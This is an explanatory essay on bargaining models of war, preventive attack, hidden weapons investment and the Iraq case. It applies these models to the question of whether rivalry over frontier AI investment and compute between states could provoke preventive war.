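# Power shifts that states choose: what models of nuclear proliferation and preventive war imply for rivalry over AI investment

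## How bargaining can fail and lead to war

A power shift between two states is a change in what each could expect to win by fighting, and so in what each can demand when they bargain. Uneven economic growth or a new weapon can cause one. Political scientists have studied power shifts mostly to explain preventive wars and the spread of nuclear weapons, and some now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. This work builds on the bargaining model of war, a theory of why states fight when they could settle.

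### Why war is a puzzle

An explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from settling, since fighting harms both. If two states can foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they can agree on that result beforehand, or on something close to it, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. So a conflict of interest, however bitter, does not explain a war. Nor does the absence of a world government, which leaves states free to fight but gives them no reason to prefer fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) traces how this view spread from the mid-1990s and reached the standard textbooks, displacing the older approach of explaining a war by what each side wanted.

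Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) turned this argument into a small model. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, so war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + b. The settlements between those limits form the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war, so a range exists whenever war costs anything.

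In Fearon's example, two players must divide 100 dollars. Either can start a fight, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the full 100. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30 dollars. A stronger player would get more of the money, but in this model strength alone does not make a fight more likely.

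The result rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the two sides can divide the prize. The third seems the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon accepts that some prizes may be indivisible but doubts that this matters much in practice, because states can add money or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if nobody can divide the prize, both sides would do better to draw lots at the odds a war would have given them, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, which makes indivisibility a commitment problem. That leaves two kinds of explanation for war: states lack information, or they cannot commit to keeping an agreement.

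### What a rival does not know

An information problem exists when a deal fails because one side does not know something relevant about the other, such as how strong it is or how willing it is to fight. In the 100-dollar game, if each player feels certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split gives both that much.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because rational states could share what they know before fighting. Fearon explains why they often can't. A state can get a better deal by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so its rival discounts what it says. Sometimes revealing the truth would also destroy a state's advantage, as when it discloses a plan for a surprise attack. In Fearon's model, state A makes a single demand of state B without knowing how large B's losses from war would be. A higher demand brings A more if B gives in, but makes B more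 likely to fight. When A's own losses from war would be small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets B first send a message that has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and finds that A makes the same demand and runs the same risk as before.

Powell thinks the informational account fits some wars badly. The two sides in a civil war usually know each other well after a few years of fighting, yet seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points to Britain in the 1930s. In a purely informational model, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will always prefer to concede it, however much that is, because conceding avoids the losses of war. But British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew surer of his aims. Fearon himself acknowledges that he knew of no clear case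 in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own military prospects were worse than they had thought, although leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve.

### Deals that one side would later break

A commitment problem exists when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and no third party can enforce it. This can happen even when neither side is ignorant or mistaken.

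One form of the commitment problem leads to preemptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first improves its odds. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers that both live rather than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If A wins with probability f when it strikes first and only s when B does, then once f − s exceeds the combined cost of war, a + b, every peaceful division leaves at least one side with reason to attack. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they began to worry about it only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

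A preventive attack is the use of force, from a limited strike to full war, to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rising state, whose power is growing, would like to avoid such an attack while it is still weak. It could offer generous terms now and promise to keep to them, but once it is stronger it can ask for more, and the declining state will have to agree. Both states can foresee this. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion.

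Germany's position in 1914 shows the logic and its limits. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans against Austria, Germany's ally. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back, since no one could have enforced it. But German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear made them more willing to risk that it would not. Fearon does not say that this fear produced the war.

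### How large a shift has to be

Powell worked out a general condition for this kind of failure. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. They value next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's, and B (no longer the name of a state) stands for the value today of all the prizes to come. M₁(t) is what state 1 can secure for itself from period t onward by fighting, and M₂(t) is the same for state 2. State 1 is rising. To keep the peace it must give state 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole prize this period. From the next period on it will never accept less than M₁(t+1), so it can credibly promise only what is left after that. If the two parts together fall short of M₂(t), state 2 fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is

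δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift in a single period exceeds the surplus. Powell writes of large, rapid shifts because a large change spread over many periods may never exceed the surplus in any one of them.

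For very patient states, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they fight only over a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, the condition can't be met, because no shift can exceed 100 points. On this reasoning, there is little reason to expect all-out preventive war between states that could ruin each other. A limited strike that the other side did not answer in kind would destroy much less, so a smaller shift would meet the condition.

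In a two-period example, a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes and lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.1 per period, so attacking is worth 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.2. The rising state can offer it at most the entire first prize. In the second period, the rising state makes the offer and needs to give only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.5, peace can be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and it does not attack. The break-even point is a fall to 0.3.

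In the case that ends in war, both states could do better with a deal. Suppose the rising state also loses 0.1 per period by fighting. If the declining state took 0.65 of the prize in both periods, it would get 1.3 instead of the 1.2 from war, and the rising state would get 0.7 instead of 0.4. But in the second period, the rising state could cut its rival's share from 0.65 to 0.1, and the rival could do no better than accept.

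The attack in this example depends on who makes the last offer. In Fearon's model the rising state makes it, as it does in a two-period version for students in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*. That version counts the cost of war only once and finds that war follows if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. If the declining state made the last offer, it could hold out for 0.3 in the second period. Peace would then give it up to 1.3, and it would not attack. Powell's inequality counts the whole surplus as available to keep the peace, so the example does not satisfy it. For it to hold with these costs, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall below 0.1. Powell's condition identifies shifts that lead to war however the states bargain, but smaller shifts can still lead to war when the rising state has more bargaining power.

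Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but the total cost of arming itself may exceed the expected cost of a war to remove the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

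None of these models predicts particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether two states finally fight is close to random. Lake and Wan think the most serious challenge to the whole approach is doubt about whether leaders are rational. The simplest models of preventive war also assume that power shifts by itself, although a state can sometimes choose whether to become stronger. Fearon noted that a rising state might have reason to limit its new strength, or give some of it away, to avoid an attack.

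### Why some analysts expect AI to shift power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. The United States and China hold most of the world's compute. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent.

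Analysts who expect frontier AI to shift power between states point above all to military science. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 navies would face a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines, which deter an attack only while they are hard to find, might become easy to find. The paper distinguishes gains that grow gradually with compute, which give a lagging state little reason to attack, from abrupt gains that quickly bring a decisive advantage and give the lagging state a much stronger reason. Abrupt gains would be a shift of the kind Powell describes. Other analysts question whether such an advantage is achievable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a state would have to reduce the harm from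 a rival's retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb the technology. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AI at or above human level would change the nuclear balance at all, or would mostly give more actors destructive capabilities. Patell and Guest add that even if a decisive advantage is impossible, a government could attack because it believes its rival is about to gain one.

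## Power shifts that befall states and power shifts they choose

In the models described so far, the shift in power is exogenous, meaning that the models take it as given and the two sides decide only how to divide the prize and whether to fight. An endogenous shift occurs only if a state chooses to invest in it, for example by starting a weapons programme. That choice affects the chance of winning in the next period, and a rival may be able to respond before the investment has changed anything. The investing state is the one that may build the new capability, and the watching state is the rival that decides how to respond.

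In the earlier two-period example, the declining state had a 0.7 probability of winning an immediate war and a 0.2 probability of winning a later one. It attacked, which left the rising state with 0.4. Suppose instead that the declining state's chance falls to 0.2 only if its rival invests in a new weapon, and that it can watch the work and attack before the weapon is ready. If the investing state builds the weapon, the watching state attacks, and the investing state gets at most 0.4. If it doesn't build, the watching state's chance of winning stays at 0.7. The investing state must then leave it 0.6 of the prize in each period, which is what it could get by fighting. The investing state keeps 0.4 in each period, or 0.8 in total. Because this is more than it would get by building, it does not build, and there is no war.

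Here the threat of attack deters the investment. The watching state might also pay the investing state not to build the weapon, or the investing state might renounce it without being asked. None of these remedies works against a shift that nobody controls. Deterrence requires the watching state to see the investment in time, and Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden investment shows how war can follow when that state might miss it.

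Models with exogenous shifts usually also assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this version, but fewer than the earlier models predict.

### How often power shifts quickly

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, counted fast shifts in power between major powers in peacetime from 1816 to 2007. They found 5 annual shifts above 10 per cent (0.25 per cent of pairs) on the economic and demographic components of a standard power index, and 111 (5.45 per cent) on the military components. Governments decide the size and budget of their militaries, while population and steel output depend on the decisions of millions of people. The count therefore suggests that fast shifts in power usually follow a government's choice to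 arm.

How much this shows depends on the index. The current version, in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs to 2022 and has six components: troop numbers, military spending, total population, urban population, iron and steel output, and energy use. For each year, the compilers calculate a state's share of the world total on each component and then average the six shares. The index does not include nuclear weapons, so a state's first bomb affects its score only through what the state spent on it. A count based on this index can therefore miss the shifts that most of the theory is about.

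Some of the movement in the index may not be real. A typing error in Russia's troop numbers for 2000 once put its score for that year at 0.11 instead of 0.05. The compilers fixed the error before they extended the data to 2007, but it shows how far one bad figure can move a score. Correlates of War also warns that each component has quirks that limit comparison over time, and counting annual changes requires such comparisons. Arithmetic may also explain part of the gap between 5 and 111. If one averages the components within each group, a jump in one series moves an average of two twice as far as an average of four.

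Military spending is a poor guide to military strength. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise spending without adding capability, and that a year's budget leaves out the weapons a state already owns. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross totals of population and output exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries because they ignore what a state must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. Kitchen accepts that an aggregate index can help scholars find broad patterns across many states, but considers it a category mistake to read one as a state's overall ability to impose its will.

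The counts suggest that military inputs jump much more often than population and heavy industry do. They do not measure changes in a state's chance of winning a war, and they do not show that slow economic shifts are harmless. Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also lead to preventive war.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

A rising state that faces attack because its power is growing could offer to limit that growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why such an offer would not always prevent war. States often bargain over weapons and troop positions, but in most models they can bargain only over the prize in dispute.

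His model has two states, A and B, and two periods. Each state knows the other's strength, war costs and preferences. War is costly, neither state seeks risk, and the winner of a war keeps the whole territory for the rest of the game. If the states can divide only territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as before. Chadefaux then adds a stock of military capabilities that they can also divide. A's share after one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. The states can split the stock as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds only slightly. Capabilities are useful only for fighting, and territory adds nothing to military strength. In each period, A proposes a division of both territory and capabilities, and B accepts or fights.

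Under these premises the states never fight, however large the shift would otherwise have been. One offer is enough to prove this. Let p be A's current chance of winning a war. A proposes to take a share p of the territory and leave the division of capabilities unchanged. If B accepts, it gets 1 − p now. In the next period the odds are still the same, so A can push B down only to what B would get by fighting then, 1 − p minus B's war cost. If B fought now, it would bear that cost a period earlier, so it does at least as well by accepting. A does better than in a war because it avoids its own war cost and gains an amount equal to B's. A does not have to promise restraint, because it never gains the power to demand more.

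The model also assumes that any agreed division of capabilities takes effect and lasts until the next round, with neither state able to rearm in between, secretly or openly. Ensuring this is often the hardest part of a real arms agreement.

Chadefaux gives historical cases in which states did bargain over power. In the 18th century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States alarmed Britain by announcing that it would build a navy "second to none". In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Tension between Britain and the United States was real, but nobody can know whether it would have led to war without the treaty. Chadefaux suspects that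 states restrain themselves more often than the record shows, because a state that expects a hostile response may never try to grow. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because shifts that never happened then count as evidence for it.

The result can fail when more than two states are involved. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against the rest. In Chadefaux's three-state case, the state in the middle may fight a declining neighbour rather than give up strength it needs against the other. He leaves out alliances, which could change the outcome.

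Domestic politics can also obstruct reductions. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a further naval agreement, which the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. A leader who carries out a reduction also cannot guarantee that a successor will maintain it.

A state cannot always divide a capability finely enough to concede the right amount. There is no half of a first nuclear weapon, for example, so a state may have to choose between conceding so much that it becomes the threatened side and conceding too little to prevent an attack. Other capabilities, such as training, morale and knowledge, are almost impossible to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this second problem matters less than it seems to, because such assets work only in combination with material ones. If power is the product of the two, a state can reduce its power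 to any level by giving up enough material assets.

### When the prize is itself a source of power

Chadefaux's basic model keeps the prize separate from the means of fighting for it. Often they are the same, since land supplies soldiers and factories can make weapons. Fearon (1996) had already studied that case in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states share a territory over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, state 1 sets a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period, so any land that state 2 gives up now weakens it later.

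In Fearon's model, state 2 never fights, because state 1 takes territory in slices just small enough that fighting over any one of them would not be worthwhile. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the damage from a war would be as bad for state 2 as losing the use of the whole territory for one period, and both states value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. State 1 then takes 1 per cent of the territory per period. Starting from an equal split, it absorbs state 2 in about fifty periods without a war. If land had no effect on strength, state 1 would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. Because land does add strength, state 2 is more willing to fight over large demands, but it still ends up losing all its territory.

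This outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds. When small gains near an equal split change the odds a lot, the state that starts out larger gradually absorbs the other. When they change the odds only a little, the concessions lead to a stable, roughly equal division.

War can become possible again if transferring a little territory causes a large shift in military power. In Fearon's example, two states have their capitals at opposite ends of a territory, with a river halfway between them. Each can defend itself while it holds its own bank but is sure to lose without it. Suppose state 1 is better at turning resources into military strength, so that it would win with probability 0.6 at an equal split. If war would do little enough damage, state 1 will not accept an equal split. State 2 might give up a narrow strip if it could trust state 1 to stop there. But giving up the strip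 would cut state 2's chance of winning from 0.4 to zero, so it fights if it cares enough about the future. The distinction that Pruet and colleagues draw between gradual and abrupt gains from AI is in effect about whether AI has a threshold like the river.

Fearon assumes that both states care equally about the future. Chadefaux found that if the rising state cares less about it than the declining one does, war can follow even without a jump, because the rising state may refuse to give up enough today to make up for its growing strength. This is hard to check against cases because nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future.

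### What makes a shift a state's choice

A power shift counts as chosen if a government could have prevented it. But how much the government would lose by preventing it matters as much as whether it could. If it would lose so much by abstaining that no credible threat or offer of payment from its rival could persuade it to, the shift is formally endogenous, but the rival has to treat it as given.

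Economic growth is usually close to that point. Governments can encourage growth through policy, but few would give it up to reassure a neighbour, and Chadefaux doubts that China would. But a stronger rival may be able to limit a state's growth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, treat growth as an investment by a weaker state whose access to resources and markets depends on a stronger one. The stronger state cannot commit to not taking a large part of the proceeds, so the weaker state invests too little. If the growth lost under peace outweighs the costs of war, the two states fight, even if the weaker one is rising. This cannot happen in Fearon's model, because the prize never changes in size and state 1 cannot take more once state 2 has accepted a division.

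Their main case is Japan, whose economy grew from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. In July 1941 the United States stopped all oil sales to Japan, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Monteiro and Debs count economic motives as one important cause among several. But the United States imposed the embargo a day after Japan began a military advance into Southeast Asia, so the case is weak evidence of how states respond to peaceful growth alone.

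A state may also have latent capacity, meaning resources it could turn into arms but has not. Kitchen compares such resources to a bottle of whisky, which makes nobody drunk until someone drinks it. On that view, power shifts only when a government chooses to arm. But if a war would last for years, a state could convert its factories after the fighting began, so the factories affect what it could expect to win even before it arms. States have bargained over latent capacity for this reason. When Russia's victories over Turkey threatened the balance of power in 1769, Austria received Polish land as compensation. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Chadefaux notes that the authority could fine members but had no physical means of enforcement. It could still give early warning if a member began to build up for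 war. Unlike the restrictions imposed on Germany after the First World War, the arrangement let West Germany grow.

Private firms build most frontier AI, and they do it for profit. A government arguably still chooses the resulting power shift if it has the legal authority to stop or redirect the work and knows enough to use that authority, even if it never does. If it lacks that authority, or if firms could move the work abroad, the shift is closer to exogenous, and a rival would be threatening a government that could not comply. The profits also mean that a country would give up more by abstaining. Governments have firmer control over whether their armed forces adopt the technology. But if a government promised not to adopt it, the firms would still have the latent capacity, and a rival would have to judge how quickly the government could put it to military use.

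Chadefaux's argument about material and immaterial assets suggests that a limit on chips could restrain a state's power even though the state cannot hand over what its researchers know. But if power depends on chips multiplied by knowledge, better methods would make up for missing chips, and the limit would have to keep falling as methods improved to hold power steady.

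## When visible investment is deterred and hidden investment leads to war

Governments rarely have a clear view of each other's weapons programmes. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro built a model in which a state may fail to detect its rival's investment, and a rational state sometimes attacks a rival that is not arming. They used the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### The order of moves

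Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The first period has four steps:

1. The investing state secretly decides whether to pay k for a new military capability, which would be ready in the second period.
2. If it invests, the watching state gets clear evidence with probability p, the detection probability. In every other case the evidence is unclear.
3. The watching state either attacks or proposes a division of the prize.
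4. If the watching state has made a proposal, the investing state accepts it or fights.

In the second period the watching state makes another proposal. If the investment went ahead and no attack came, the investing state is now stronger and can demand more. An attack always stops the investment and leaves the balance of power where it was.

The letters p and B had other meanings in earlier models. Here B is the investing state's gain from arming, discounted to the present. If that state could get w₀ by fighting without the new capability and w₁ by fighting with it, and both states value the next period at a fraction δ of this one, then B = δ(w₁ − w₀). The watching state never offers more than its rival could get by fighting, so B is also what the watching state loses if the capability appears. The letter c stands for what the two states together lose by fighting a preventive war in the first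 period. The watching state would have kept that amount in a settlement, so it bears the whole loss.

### When a threat is enough

War requires B to exceed both k and c. If B is no greater than k, the investing state does not build the capability because it is not worth the investment. If B exceeds k but not c, the investing state builds it and power shifts peacefully, because the watching state does better to accept a weaker position than to attack, even when it has proof of the investment.

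When B exceeds both costs, the outcome depends on whether the investment is likely to be detected. Suppose the watching state attacks if it sees clear evidence of investment and otherwise makes its usual offer. An investing state then pays k for certain but gains B only if its rival fails to detect the investment, which happens with probability 1 − p. It therefore does not invest if (1 − p)B is at most k, and the watching state then has no reason to attack on unclear evidence. If detection is certain, this condition always holds, so a fully visible investment never leads to war, however large the shift it would bring. In Powell's model, where the shift is exogenous, a large enough shift does lead to war.

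The condition can also be written as p ≥ 1 − k/B, so the required chance of detection depends on the size of the gain relative to the cost of the investment. If a government expected a weapon or an AI system to bring gains worth twenty times its cost, its rival would need at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the work in time.

### When the rival might get away with it

If detection falls short of that level, neither state can act predictably. If the investing state never built, the watching state would ignore unclear evidence, and the investing state would then gain by building. If it always built, the watching state would always attack, and building would waste k. In Debs and Monteiro's equilibrium, each state acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

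Let r be the chance that the watching state keeps the peace after unclear evidence. The investing state is indifferent when its expected gain, (1 − p)rB, equals k, which gives

r = k / [(1 − p)B]

Let q be the chance that the investing state builds. An attack after unclear evidence costs the watching state c and saves it B if its rival is in fact building. Given unclear evidence, the chance of that is q(1 − p)/(1 − qp). Multiplying it by B and setting the result equal to c gives

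q = 1 / [p + (1 − p)B/c]

The watching state always attacks after clear evidence. These probabilities make sense even if governments do not choose their actions at random. One can read q as the watching state's estimate of the probability that its rival is building, and 1 − r as the rival's estimate of the probability of an attack when the evidence is unclear.

With B = 0.30, c = 0.10 and k = 0.06, peace is assured once p reaches 0.8, because the expected gain from investing is then 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, no more than its cost. At p = 0.5, the investing state builds half the time. The watching state gets clear evidence in half of those cases, or 25 per cent of the time, and then always attacks. In the other 75 per cent, it keeps the peace with probability 0.06/0.15 = 0.4 and attacks with probability 0.6. The total probability of war is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. The rival is not building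 in half of all cases, and the watching state attacks in 60 per cent of these. These mistaken preventive attacks have a probability of 0.30, so they make up 43 per cent of the wars.

| Detection probability | Chance of investment | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken | Chance that the capability is completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% | 67% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 43% | 10% |
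| 0.7 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.79 | 70% | 58% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 0% | no wars | 0% |

In this model, the watching state reads the evidence correctly and still sometimes attacks an innocent rival. It knows that the rival may be innocent, but it attacks deliberately because waiting looks no better.

### What better detection changes

Debs and Monteiro prove that as detection improves, war becomes less likely and a smaller share of wars is mistaken. The example shows both effects. Their proofs do not cover how often the investing state builds, but their formula for q implies that it builds more often as p rises, until p reaches the threshold and it stops building entirely. Better detection makes an unclear report more reassuring, because a state that was building would probably have been detected. The watching state therefore stays willing to attack on unclear evidence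 only if investment is more common to begin with.

Better monitoring therefore does not always reduce both war and arming in the model. Debs and Monteiro write that inspections prevent proliferation if they are "sufficiently informative", and that qualification matters. In the example, raising detection from 0.5 to 0.7 makes war rarer but makes the rival more likely to end up with the capability. As detection improves, the watching state attacks less often on unclear evidence, so a state that invests always has the same chance of completing the work, k/B or 20 per cent. The rival completes the capability more often because it invests more often.

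Below the threshold, better detection also leaves both states' expected payoffs unchanged. The watching state gets, on average, only what an immediate war would give it, and the investing state gets what it would have had without the option to build. The whole benefit, worth 0.10 to the watching state, comes when p reaches 0.8. Real governments can't measure their detection probability to the nearest point, so the drop from 58 per cent to zero is not a forecast, but it does suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring may disappoint.

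The overall probability of war simplifies to 1 − k/[pc + (1 − p)B]. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that war becomes more likely as the cost of preventive war falls relative to the shift it would avert. This holds when the shift grows, and when c falls from above B to below it, since war then becomes possible. But once war is possible, a further fall in c makes it slightly less likely, because the investing state becomes more cautious. At p = 0.5, cutting c from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers the chance of war from 70 to 68 per cent and raises the share of wars that are mistaken from 43 to 51 per cent.

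### How long an attack disarms its target

In the longer version of the model, which has no last period, an attack prevents the target from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. Debs and Monteiro find that a larger N widens the range of conditions in which war can happen. Within that range, a larger N makes war less likely but increases the share of wars that are mistaken.

Suppose both states value each period half as much as the one before, and arming would bring gains worth 0.30 in total, spread over all later periods. The other costs are unchanged, and the probability of detection is 0.5. If an attack disarms the target for one period, the target arms with probability 0.44, war follows with probability 0.69, and 48 per cent of wars are mistaken. If an attack disarms the target permanently, these figures become 0.33, 0.67 and 60 per cent.

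An attack with lasting effects is worth more to the watching state, so less suspicion is enough to justify it, and the target responds by arming less. But the watching state attacks on unclear evidence just as often as before, because that rate depends only on its rival's costs and benefits from arming. More of those attacks therefore hit a state that is not arming. On this account, a powerful state that can reliably disarm others is especially likely to attack the wrong target.

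When the states interact repeatedly, the watching state can also offer concessions in return for the rival's restraint. But an attack would disarm the rival without any concessions, so each concession makes attacking more tempting, and the deal can fail even when both states are very patient.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and later found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them. Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government could still have chosen this war. American leaders expected an Iraqi nuclear weapon to protect Saddam Hussein from any outside attempt to remove him, so the shift in power they feared was large. After the easy victory of 1991, they expected another easy war. Iraq had agreed in September 2002 to readmit United Nations inspectors after nearly four years, but the inspections produced ambiguous results.

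The terrorist attacks of September 2001 help to explain the timing. They made the government less confident that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, which in the model is a fall in p. They also raised the perceived stakes, because officials feared that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, though Debs and Monteiro call the intelligence behind this fear flimsy. They connect the fear to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which called for treating an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain. In the model, however, an attack on unclear evidence is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is building exceeds c/B, which is one third in the example. A 1 per cent chance would justify war only if the expected harm were more than a hundred times the cost of the war.

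Unlike Iraq, North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war would have been far more damaging than one against Iraq. That threat also left the United States with few options against North Korea already, so a nuclear weapon would have changed less. Debs and Monteiro conclude that B did not exceed c. The contrast supports the theory better than Iraq alone does, since the same government faced both states in the same years. But nobody measured B, c or p in either case, and Debs and Monteiro judged their relative sizes after the outcomes were known.

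Scholars also disagree about why the United States went to war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a "security school", which stresses fear of weapons and terrorism, and a "hegemony school", which holds that the United States wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, Iraq is a poor example of a preventive attack on a suspected investment. Debs and Monteiro accept that people can still debate whether the weapons were the real motive or a useful political argument.

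### Lake's objections

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake had argued that explaining the Iraq War required a behavioural theory, one that allows leaders to deceive themselves. He agreed that the two governments had a commitment problem, but thought the Bush administration's belief that Saddam was uniquely evil had made it impossible to solve. He attributed both governments' failures of information to self-deception. Lake later welcomed Debs and Monteiro's model as a useful addition and agreed with them about the effect of September 2001 and the contrast with North Korea, but he challenged their account of Iraq on several points.

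The model's account of war depends on uncertainty, but Lake denied that American leaders were uncertain. He wrote that everyone in the administration firmly believed that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Although this belief was false, it put them in the position of a state with full information. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out, and that they could not be sure of detecting a later attempt in time.

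In the model, clear evidence appears only if the rival is building, so the watching state is never wrongly certain. Allowing false alarms changes the results a good deal, because no detection probability short of certainty then guarantees peace. If the rival never built, the watching state would know that any alarm was false and would ignore it, and the rival would then gain by building. With the same costs, p at 0.9, and alarms in 5 per cent of the cases in which the rival is not building, the rival builds about 3 per cent of the time. War happens about 6 per cent of the time, much less often than at p = 0.5, but false alarms cause two thirds of the wars. This variant comes closer to the Iraq case that Lake describes, although it still does not explain why officials believed what they did.

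Lake also asked why Saddam did not prove that he had no programme once war was plainly coming, and answered that Saddam wanted to keep Iran and potential rebels at home unsure. Debs and Monteiro replied that Saddam had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade without provoking an invasion, so this could not be the basic cause of the war. Later research explains Iraq's resistance to inspections differently. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of captured Iraqi records, finds that officials feared punishment for whatever they admitted. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, notes that both revealing more and denying everything kept the sanctions in place.

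Lake's point about costs deserves a fuller answer than it got. The administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but did not consider the anarchy that followed. A realistic estimate would have raised c and lowered N, and might have removed the case for war. Debs and Monteiro take the low expected cost as given. They concede that their framework cannot explain where a government's preferences come from, and that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had no weapons. They add that explaining the war does not justify it. By 2025 Lake and Wan could point to a growing body of work that still treats leaders as rational but looks at their personal incentives, which may favour a war that is bad for their country.

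The exchange also clarified how the two standard explanations for war are related. Lake thought Debs and Monteiro had turned a commitment problem into an information problem. They answered that war over a chosen power shift requires both. Iraq could not commit to staying unarmed, but this would not have mattered if the United States had been sure it would detect any attempt to arm early enough to respond.

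### Did inspections already offer a way out?

William Spaniel argued that imperfect information could not explain the Iraq War. Inspectors gather information, but they also make the cheapest places to build a weapon unusable, which raises the cost of building, k, for a state that still wants one. In the example, raising k from 0.06 to 0.09 lowers the detection probability needed for peace from 0.8 to 0.7. A higher k also reduces the concessions needed to persuade a state not to build.

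Spaniel thought that Saddam had reason to doubt American threats until mid-February 2003, when about 100,000 troops had gathered in Kuwait. Saddam then began to disclose more. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, later recalled that Iraqi officials became almost frantic in submitting material. Spaniel argued that if uncertainty had been the problem, this was the time for the United States to negotiate, but it went to war the next month.

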